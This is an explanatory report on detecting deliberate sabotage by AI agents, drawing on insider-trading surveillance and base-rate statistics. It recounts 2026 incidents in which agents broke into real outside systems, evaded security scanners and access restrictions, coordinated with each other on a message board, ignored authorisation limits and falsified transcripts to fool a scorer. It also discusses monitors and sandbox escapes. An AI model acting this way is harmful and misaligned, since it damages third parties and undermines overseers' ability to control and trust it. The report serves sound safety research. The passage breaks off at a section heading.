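# Detecting rare deliberate sabotage by AI agents from few confirmed examples

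## What is being looked for, and why is it compared with insider trading?

Sabotage detection in AI is the search for harmful acts that AI agents commit on purpose. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task through many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Each run leaves a transcript, the full record of the agent's messages, written reasoning, tool calls and results. Developers hold enormous numbers of transcripts, but investigators have confirmed very few acts of sabotage in them. Stock market regulators have faced a similar problem with insider trading for decades, because few cases are proven and no one has ruled on whether nearly all other trades were legal. If the two problems are similar in the relevant ways, AI developers could borrow methods that regulators have already tried.

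### Two analysts at work

Suppose an analyst at an AI company is reviewing a week of transcripts, mostly from agents that fix bugs, run experiments and clean data. In one run, a researcher asked the agent to tidy the script that scores a safety test, and the agent's new version leaves some failures out of the count, so the tested model looks safer. The agent's reasoning mentions duplicate entries, and some of the entries really were duplicates. The agent may have made an ordinary programming error, cut a corner to finish the job, or left out the failures deliberately, so that the tested model would pass. The changed line of code is the same in all three cases. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which agents did act deliberately, covertly changing code and mislabeling transcripts to influence what happened downstream.

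An analyst at FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, might review the trades from the week before a takeover. Most buyers in such a week have innocent reasons. *FINRA Plays a Vital Role in Exposing Insider Trading* (Braine) describes one of FINRA's cases. When the oil company BP announced that it would buy TravelCenters, TravelCenters' stock rose by more than 70 percent, and everyone who had bought shortly beforehand made money. One of those buyers was Tyler Loudon, whose wife was working on the deal in BP's mergers department. He had learned about the deal from her and made $1.7 million.

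FINRA opened an investigation and sent both companies requests for information. Loudon's wife mentioned the inquiry to him, and a week later he confessed to her. She told her supervisor, BP's lawyers told FINRA, and FINRA referred the matter to the federal authorities. Loudon pleaded guilty to securities fraud. His order to buy would have looked much like anyone else's, and in Braine's account the decisive evidence was his confession, which he made only after learning of the inquiry.

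### What counts as sabotage

Sabotage is a harmful act that an agent takes knowingly against the intent of those it works for. This definition starts from Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report on its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic used "sabotage" for autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophe and are taken by a misaligned model, one whose behavior departs from what its developers intend. The term covers only part of misalignment. It excludes sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, and test-hardcoding, which is writing a program that merely outputs the answers a test expects. It also excludes harm in which a person's deliberate acts play the central part, as when a criminal directs an agent to attack someone. A summary published alongside the report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), also excludes hallucination.

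Anthropic's definition depends on how bad the eventual outcome is. That suits a report on catastrophic risk, but it is hard to apply to transcripts, because a week of records will seldom show whether a corrupted experiment would have contributed to a disaster years later. The records may well contain evidence of what the agent knew, so the definition above emphasizes knowledge and does not require a catastrophic outcome.

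Knowledge also separates sabotage from error. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes a misaligned system, which knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from a mistaken one, which does not realize that harm will follow. Its example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

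Shah and colleagues define "know" broadly, however. It covers any reason for the harm that lies inside the system or its training, including one that the model could not put into words and that researchers could find only by examining its internal activations. By this definition, even sycophancy counts as knowing harm. The definition is sensible for deciding what to correct in training, but too broad for accusing an agent of sabotage, which requires something closer to awareness that the people in charge would object. Awareness can also be hard to judge. They imagine a model that learns to trade stocks and is rewarded for profit but penalized whenever its trainers catch it trading on inside information. Such a model might come to "honestly believe" that its trades were legitimate.

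Of the behaviors that resemble sabotage, overeager work on an assigned task is the hardest to distinguish from it. In 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises that their instructions described as simulated. The company found that the models were reckless, meaning they were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and that their reasoning was biased, meaning they interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything, which are good reasons not to call the incidents sabotage, however serious the harm. But these findings don't establish what the models knew. Anthropic first said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It later withdrew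 this, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about belief based solely on what the models said they believed. An agent that talks itself out of noticing something is neither fully ignorant of it nor fully aware of it.

Definitions have also changed over time, even within one company. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, counts tampering that raises the risk of catastrophe whether the model does it "inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals". *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the company's August 2026 definitions, which place misalignment in the model's internal computation and say it need not be observable, so scheming counts even when the output looks benign. Honest mistakes fall outside that threat model. Anyone who pools confirmed cases from several sources has to check which definition each source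 used, since an accidental corruption of safety research would qualify under the February definition but not the August one.

### What counts as insider trading

The SEC's *Insider Trading* page defines illegal insider trading as buying or selling a security on the basis of material, nonpublic information, in breach of a duty or other relationship of trust and confidence. Information is "material" if it is important enough to matter to a reasonable investor. The offence can also include passing such information on ("tipping"), trading by the person who receives the tip, and trading by someone who misappropriates the information. The SEC has therefore brought cases against company officers, their friends and relatives, employees of law firms and printers, and government staff.

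The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal securities regulator and brings civil cases against offenders. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a not-for-profit body, authorized by Congress and supervised by the SEC, that oversees the country's brokerage firms and more than 624,000 brokers. FINRA says it writes and enforces rules for its member firms and monitors the stock and options markets. When its staff find suspicious trading, they make a referral, passing the case to an authority that can investigate further or prosecute.

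### Counting hits and misses

Both analysts need the same few terms to describe how well a detector works. Suppose ten of 1,000 transcripts contain sabotage. A detector, which might be a simple rule, a trained classifier or another AI model, flags forty of the 1,000 for review. Each flagged transcript is called an alert.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 8 | 2 | 10 |
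| Innocent records | 32 | 958 | 990 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all records that are true cases, in this example 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent. Recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent records that it flags, here 32 of 990, or about 3.2 percent. Precision is the share of alerts that are true cases, here 8 of 40, or 20 percent.

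People often confuse the last two measures because both concern false alarms, but one is a share of all innocent records and the other is a share of all alerts. This detector does not flag almost 97 percent of innocent records, yet four out of five of its alerts are wrong because innocent records far outnumber guilty ones.

In practice, an analyst never sees the whole table. The analyst has a few confirmed positives, which are records that an investigation has established to be true cases, and many unlabeled records, which nobody has judged. Suppose investigators have confirmed three of the ten cases, all among the alerts. The other 997 records are unlabeled, and seven of those are sabotage. An analyst who treats "unlabeled" as "innocent" will calculate a recall of 100 percent (three out of three) and a precision of 7.5 percent (three out of forty). The detector will seem to have caught every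 case when it missed two, and its alerts will look much less useful than they are.

### The parallel and its limits

Proven cases are scarce in both fields, but more so for AI sabotage. FINRA made over 450 insider-trading referrals in 2023, according to Braine. A referral is only a suspicion worth pursuing, but enough have led to trials to give regulators a set of cases tested in court. AI developers have no comparable set, and many of the clearest examples of deliberate sabotage come from experiments like those of Lynch and colleagues, in which researchers built the situation where the agent misbehaved.

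Proven cases are few, and the rest of the market's activity is vast and unlabeled. FINRA's *Key Statistics* puts the latest daily average at 716 billion market events. Options trades are easier to compare with referrals. FINRA reports an average of 5.6 million listed options transactions a day in 2023, or about 1.4 billion over a year of some 250 trading days. That is roughly three million options trades for each insider-trading referral that year, before counting any stocks or bonds. The ratio gives only a sense of scale, because one referral can cover many trades.

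Anthropic's 2026 investigation covered roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million of them for a Claude model to review, and the search found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as severe. But the first pass looked for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed an agent that quietly spoiled an experiment without going online. Most of the transcripts therefore remain unlabeled for sabotage.

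The people or agents responsible may also hide what they do. A trader who knows the law has a strong reason to make a purchase look ordinary. Whether an agent can hide its actions depends on the model. Anthropic concluded in a 2025 report that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning or actions on complex tasks, even when instructed to. In the same report, Anthropic warned that models in the relatively near future might be able to intentionally subvert its assessments and safeguards. Models have become far more capable since then, so the finding about Opus 4 is weak evidence about current ones.

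A purchase of TravelCenters stock was lawful or criminal depending on what the buyer knew and how he had learned it. Similarly, an agent's edit to a scoring script can be a blunder or sabotage, depending on what the agent understood. In one respect, someone investigating an agent has better evidence of knowledge, since a transcript contains much of what the agent read before it acted, whereas FINRA has to reconstruct who might have spoken to whom. But an agent's purpose is harder to establish. An insider trader's motive is usually money, and a prosecutor need not show any wish to harm the company. An agent has no such obvious motive, and its written reasoning may be incomplete or slanted.

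Some writers take the comparison much further. *I'm Sorry Dave (2025)*, a paper on personnel security, describes an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access, and says the definition works equally well for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". This explains why insiders are the natural comparison, since an agent with permission to edit a script does not need to break into anything, just as Loudon did not need to break into BP. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* calls the potential risk from AI models with privileged access "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders.

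In *Artificial Insider*, a legal study of AI systems that might themselves commit insider trading, Manabat (2026) points out that AI systems don't face the social and moral pressure or the civil and criminal penalties that people do. Market surveillance can do some good even with poor recall, because catching a fraction of offenders may deter many others. Nobody has shown that catching one AI agent deters the next. A developer can retrain the model or remove its access, but only after someone has found the problem.

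The parallel is therefore a hypothesis. Methods that catch insider trading may not catch sabotage by AI agents, even if the data look similar, particularly because insider trading investigators can learn from years of court cases, while people looking for sabotage have only a few disputed incidents and a collection of experiments. We can test the hypothesis by checking whether methods from market surveillance, or statistical methods made for data with few labels, find more true cases in agents' transcripts for the same amount of human review.

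## What have AI agents been confirmed to do, and was it deliberate?

The best-documented cases of AI agents harming real computer systems come from investigations that Anthropic and OpenAI published in the summer and fall of 2026. Nobody disputes that the agents caused the harm, but it was hard to determine what they understood at the time, and the answer differs between incidents.

### How Anthropic found four incidents

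On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes this first search, which covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By July 24, staff had found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

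All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Anthropic told the models in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it open. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

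The search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and it missed a whole set in which models had internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The missed set contained a fourth incident from January, earlier than the other three.

Anthropic then ran the scan of 481 million transcripts described earlier and found nothing else as severe. The transcripts included all the records of its security-testing team, many evaluations unrelated to security, training environments, and the logs of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work. Only about 2 percent of the transcripts passed the first stage and reached the Claude model that reviewed them. The scan found all four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic already knew what those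 incidents looked like when it designed the scan.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a similar result from a separate review of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. Automated monitors looked for agents that had broken out of their sandbox, the isolated environment in which they run. Anthropic found no such escapes where it had used its own sandbox tooling. It did find models taking advantage of badly configured sandboxes, but none compromised an outside system.

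The four incidents involved seven runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs of one exercise. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | Runs | What it did | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a real company that had nearly the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
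| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software on a public registry, then used credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target had shut down | Simulated, until it recognized a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into a third party's system and read one person's personal information, after trying and failing to end its task | Part of the exercise |

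### Reconstructing what a model knew

The transcripts showed what each model had done, and Anthropic's investigators began with the model's written reasoning to learn what it had understood. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its software would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution" if its internet access were real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it encountered gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that they were staged. Such reasoning is the most direct evidence available, but models do not write down everything that influences them.

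The investigators also questioned the models by cutting off a transcript at a chosen point, inserting a question from a human, and collecting many answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 had committed itself to publishing the software, as many as 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. About 180 actions later, only about 15 percent did, although the model had been gathering more evidence that the systems were real. It acknowledged possible harm 27 percent of the time when the investigators described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read, and 13 percent of the time otherwise. Small changes in the wording of a question also changed the answers, so no single answer can be treated as a confession.

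A third source of evidence was the models' activations, the internal numerical states from which a model produces its next word. One Anthropic tool describes activations in plain English. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these the tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although the model's text showed no doubt. Another tool found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often in sentences where the model called the environment simulated than in comparable sentences (11.6 percent of positions against 8.2 percent). Anthropic treats both results as weak evidence, because the first tool's descriptions can contain made-up details and the second tool only scores single words.

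The most informative method was to re-run the model. The investigators choose a point in the transcript, keep everything before it, alter one piece of evidence, and let the model continue. This is close to a test that is impossible with a person, such as returning Tyler Loudon to the moment before he bought his TravelCenters shares to see whether he would have bought them without his wife's information. The investigators repeat the re-run many times, since a model can respond differently each time, and another AI model judges how often the harmful act recurs. If altering the evidence on some question changes how often the model commits the harmful act, the model's view of that question probably influenced the original act.

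Re-running also has weaknesses, because the altered evidence may not look quite real and the model can still see its earlier misbehavior, which may encourage more. Comparisons between two versions of the evidence are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 had spent most of its run attacking the practice system without success. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and came across the real one. It wrote that the website and the users in the database were real, and carried on. The model may have assumed that the organizers of the exercise had arranged for a real company to take part, so the harm may not have been deliberate, although this at first looks like the clearest case of deliberate harm among the four. Anthropic tested this possibility by re-running the model with different evidence.

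| What Anthropic added | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, bypass a login or scan the system | Any action against the real company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system denying access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

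The published percentages are all multiples of 1/48, which suggests that Anthropic re-ran each version 48 times. If so, the difference between 69 and 67 percent is a single re-run and is not meaningful. The fall to 23 percent is far too large to be due to chance. The result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent.

More evidence that the company was real made no difference, presumably because Opus 4.7 had already accepted that it was. Evidence about permission made a large difference, so the attack seems to have depended on the model's assumption that it was allowed to attack. When Anthropic asked directly, the model answered 89 percent of the time that the company was real and 75 percent of the time that it was authorized to access the system. Together, these beliefs are consistent with an agent that meant to do its job.

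A cautious saboteur might also have stopped at an explicit prohibition, since it could no longer claim ignorance afterward. Re-running alone can't rule that out, but nothing in the model's reasoning or answers suggests it. The better criticism is that the model had hardly thought about permission. It questioned who owned the system, or whether it had authorization, in only 1.5 percent of re-runs. When the investigators asked who exactly had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. It had assumed it had permission and had not asked that question in 10 or more hours of work. This was serious recklessness, but it fell short of knowingly acting against the wishes of the people in charge.

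### Acting on a convenient belief

The same method gave a more troubling result for Mythos 5. Anthropic re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the software, and altered the evidence to make the internet look more obviously real. The share of re-runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent. But it took steps outside the exercise in about 45 percent of re-runs whether the evidence pointed to a real internet or a simulated one.

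When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the software by its original route, although in 22 percent of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it. A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task also helped, stopping the model 90 percent of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40 percent of the time when the model had taken three more turns since reading it.

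Mythos 5 was capable of reading the evidence correctly. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence without the earlier context, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognized such evidence as real in only three places, about 1 percent of its actions. When it admitted some chance of real harm and investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent. Its repeated statements that everything was simulated also misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

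Training partly explains this. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations, so a model that is unsure may have learned to assume that it is in one. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model took a reckless, dishonest or destructive action and excused it by saying that the environment was simulated, which was true. Anthropic later built simulated versions of the capture-the-flag incident, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. In all of those harmful runs, it had written that the whole environment or the people in it were fake. This is consistent with the model needing an excuse before it does harm. However, because the test environments were fake, these runs are weak evidence of what the model would do if it were sure that its environment was real.

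It is debatable whether a belief of this kind counts as ignorance. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning, but wrote that the model's answers around the time it committed to the plan suggest that it "knowingly took actions that might be harmful". Knowing that an action might do harm is different from knowing that it will, so this incident narrowly counts as recklessness rather than deliberate harm.

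The internal research model's behavior was easier to excuse. When its practice target shut down, it spent a long time testing whether the internet it had found was real, and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. Its reading of the evidence was biased, because it classed only 31 percent of the evidence as indicating a real internet, while a fresh copy classed 66 percent of the same evidence that way. But the investigators also re-ran it from the point where it discovered that its target was gone, and told it that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. It gave up within four turns every time, which an agent that wanted to break into other people's systems would have had no reason to do.

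The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, then tried to abort the task without being invited to. The attempt failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software, and the model tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic has not examined this incident as closely as the others. The model never described its targets as simulated, but it treated them as part of the exercise in 87 percent of its reasoning passages and did not question in any of them whether it had permission.

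### What Anthropic concluded, and who has checked it

In its July account, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that their targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew its claim about what the models believed. The July account had also expressed cautious optimism because the research model, the newest of the three, stopped by itself once it recognized a real company. But when the investigators re-ran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, so its original decision to stop may have been largely luck.

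The September assessment instead attributed the behavior to recklessness and biased reasoning, and it found no coordination between agents. It also found that the models concealed nothing, which matters because hiding evidence is one of the better signs that someone knows they are doing wrong. This finding isn't conclusive for Mythos 5, though, because an agent that has convinced itself that everything is a simulation has no reason to conceal its actions.

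Anthropic made all of these judgments about its own models, and it relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results because there were too many for its staff to check by hand. An outside investigation by METR should help. METR has signed an agreement that gives it broad access to transcripts and Anthropic's employees for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. It does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. A METR review published in October covers a different subject. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the company's August risk report, using only the report itself.

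### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's search is much stronger evidence that agents knew what they were doing. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

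In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to attack a practice program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, without internet access. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Stuck agents began to leave messages for one another in an internal system they all used to download software, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

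About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and some 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most were copies of an unreleased research model. They had already worked out how to obtain the flags by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. The scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their results.

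OpenAI had clearly instructed the agents to exploit only the specified flaw, and their reasoning shows that they understood this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical or malicious, so the others also had the knowledge needed to object. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and the agent did not do so in any of them.

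Unlike Anthropic's models, some of these agents also tampered with evidence. At least 20 percent showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contain entries that the agents had falsified. All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognize, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler ones. The agents' stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, and they very rarely reasoned about deceiving people. Still, anyone using transcripts to detect sabotage has to consider that an agent may have altered them.

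Between July 13 and July 19, after the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI attributes the whole episode to a combination of cheating to obtain a reward, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and the agents' tendency to adopt one another's goals.

That last tendency makes intent harder to judge. One agent hesitated because it had no authorization to harm a real company's infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent welcomed this as authorization and went ahead. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken such messages for instructions, and that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate with other agents in some settings. This may excuse a few of the agents, but not those that had written down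 what the user authorized and then ignored it.

The evidence about what these 700 agents knew is also limited. The investigators checked for awareness of wrongdoing in only 10 to 30 transcripts. They had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5 percent of the agents involved, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The analysis still used about $400,000 worth of computing. Confirming that an act was deliberate is expensive, which will limit how many confirmed cases anyone can collect.

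### Smaller breaches

Other reports from 2026 describe milder acts, some of which were plainly deliberate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, describes a model that can work unsupervised for very long periods. During limited internal use, OpenAI told the model to post the results of an experiment only to an internal channel, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on a public site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions that blocked its access to the site. A misunderstanding could explain where it chose to post, since its instructions conflicted, but less easily explains why it evaded the restrictions.

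In another case, the same model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing. It wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner, so the evasion was deliberate, but the model did not try to hide it from the user. OpenAI paused access to the model, added a monitor that reviews a whole run instead of one action at a time, and then restored limited access. It added the monitor because each step in a run can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the overall result. Anyone labeling examples faces the same problem, since a single action from such a run might look innocent.

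Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups a further set of cases into four types. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and evaded the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behavior much less severe than in the four earlier incidents, but a press report, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026), described the agents as having meddled with those sites. Working around a restriction generally requires some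 awareness of it, so the agents may well have acted knowingly in several of these cases, though they caused little harm.

### How many of these cases are sabotage?

The Hugging Face incident meets the definition of sabotage. The agents broke into another company's systems even though at least some of them wrote that the user had not authorized this. They did this to pass a test and to help one another pass it, not to hurt OpenAI, but the definition does not require malice.

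None of Anthropic's four incidents clearly qualifies. Opus 4.7 and the early version of Opus 4.6 assumed they had permission, and the research model had mostly convinced itself that its targets were simulated. Mythos 5 is a borderline case. If acting despite a known risk counts as knowledge, it would qualify, and the total would rise from one incident to two.

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report defines sabotage more narrowly, emphasizing catastrophe and excluding test-hardcoding, which could reduce the count of confirmed cases to zero. The attack on Hugging Face was far more harmful than test-hardcoding, but it had the same aim of getting a passing score without doing the task.

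A looser definition would raise the count considerably. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including fabricating results and trying to cover their tracks. The incidents came from an assessment of internally used agents to which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed. Acting deliberately and against users' intentions meets two parts of the definition of sabotage, but researchers would still have to check whether each incident did harm before using the 44 as confirmed positives.

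On the strict definition, a detector has one well-documented incident to learn from, or two at most. There are many more transcripts, but their number is misleading because the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were nearly all copies of one model, working on the same test in the same week and reading one another's messages. A detector given all of their transcripts would in effect be trained on one event 700 times. It might learn to recognize talk of flags, scorers and message boards, which would be little help in finding an agent that quietly leaves failures out of a safety test. The only examples of that behavior are still simulated ones, like those of Lynch and colleagues.

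Anthropic's seven runs may be valuable because investigators examined most of them closely enough to conclude that they were probably not sabotage, which investigators almost never do with records of harmful behavior. A detector that cannot distinguish Opus 4.7's unexamined assumption from the Hugging Face agents' open disregard of their instructions will flag both, and people will have to tell them apart.

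## Why does an accurate detector fail when the target is rare?

Suppose a developer's agents produce 10 million transcripts in a week, and ten of them contain sabotage. A detector with a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent flags nine of the ten. It also flags about 100,000 of the 9,999,990 transcripts without sabotage, so only about one alert in 11,000 is a true case.

Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general relationship. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

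precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of all transcripts that are true alerts, and the denominator adds the share that are false alerts. With *b* at one in a million, precision is about 0.009 percent. The rule is easier to use with odds, because an alert multiplies the odds that a transcript is a true case by *r*/*f*, which is 90 in this example. The alert is quite informative, but 90 times one in a million is still a very small chance.

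If the developer wants one alert in ten to be real, a detector that raises nine true alerts can raise only 81 false ones. That requires a false-positive rate of about 8 in a million, more than a thousand times lower than 1 percent. Better recall would hardly relax this requirement, because a detector that caught all ten cases could still raise only 90 false alerts, or 9 in a million.

Such rates are within reach. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding transcripts over five months, and about 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately provoking misbehavior. Even if all of those alerts were false, the false-positive rate at that severity was at most about 50 in a million. But a detector that is hard to trigger will raise few false alarms even if it misses real sabotage. OpenAI says the monitor caught everything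 that employees had separately reported, which is encouraging, though employees may not have noticed every case.

### Intruders and spies

Computer security researchers faced the same problem decades ago. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that writes a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. The base rate is 20 in a million, 20 times the rate in the transcript example. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of the alerts are real. Cutting recall to 70 percent lowers precision only to 58 percent. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2 percent even with perfect recall.

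Several detectors of the time had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. Signature detectors, which look for known patterns of attack, did best, but in the largest evaluation their recall fell sharply on new attacks. Anomaly detectors, which flag unusual activity and so might catch new attacks, had much higher false-positive rates. These products are long obsolete, but anyone looking for sabotage by AI agents faces the same choice between the two approaches and has very few known patterns to start from.

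Axelsson also expected operators to stop paying attention if half of their alarms were false, although at the time nobody had tested this in intrusion detection. Some newer evidence supports this. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user to approve each risky command, and nearly all of the commands are harmless. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through such requests and replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for replacing human approval with an automatic check, and the testers had none of their own code at stake, so professional analysts may well do better. Still, the result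 suggests that false alarms not only waste people's time but also make them worse at recognizing a real threat.

The best-known example of this problem is in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It considers a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, including ten spies, and a lie detector more accurate than the evidence supported.

| | Set to catch most spies | Set to limit false alarms |
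|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail the test | 1,598 | 39 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The stricter setting classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly but lets eight of the ten spies pass. Clearing everyone without a test would be correct 99.9 percent of the time, so the share of correct answers is a useless measure when the target is rare. The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on for screening their employees.

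The council also calculated the number of false alarms per true detection under different assumptions. The figures below, from its appendix *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, are for a test that catches 80 percent of the guilty. The accuracy index runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test.

| Base rate | False alarms per detection, accuracy index 0.60 | False alarms per detection, accuracy index 0.90 |
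|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| 1 in 10 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 73 | 21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 741 | 208 |

Replacing a test barely better than guessing with a good one cuts false alarms by a factor of three or four, while raising the base rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 cuts them by a factor of about 1,000. The exact factors depend on a simplified statistical model, but the council expected their rough size to hold for any realistic test.

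This suggests searching where the target is more common. The US Department of Energy later cut its polygraph program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people produces fewer false alarms, but each alarm becomes more credible only if the smaller group contains a larger share of spies. An AI developer could similarly focus on agents that edit safety tests, if sabotage is more common among them.

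Reading only a random sample of transcripts doesn't increase the share of alerts that are true, because it removes true and false alerts in the same proportion. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's document, reports that Anthropic's internal monitoring samples one type of traffic at a rate of 0.2 percent. Only about one in 500 of any sabotage cases in that traffic would reach the monitor, however accurate it is.

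### Why good test results don't carry over

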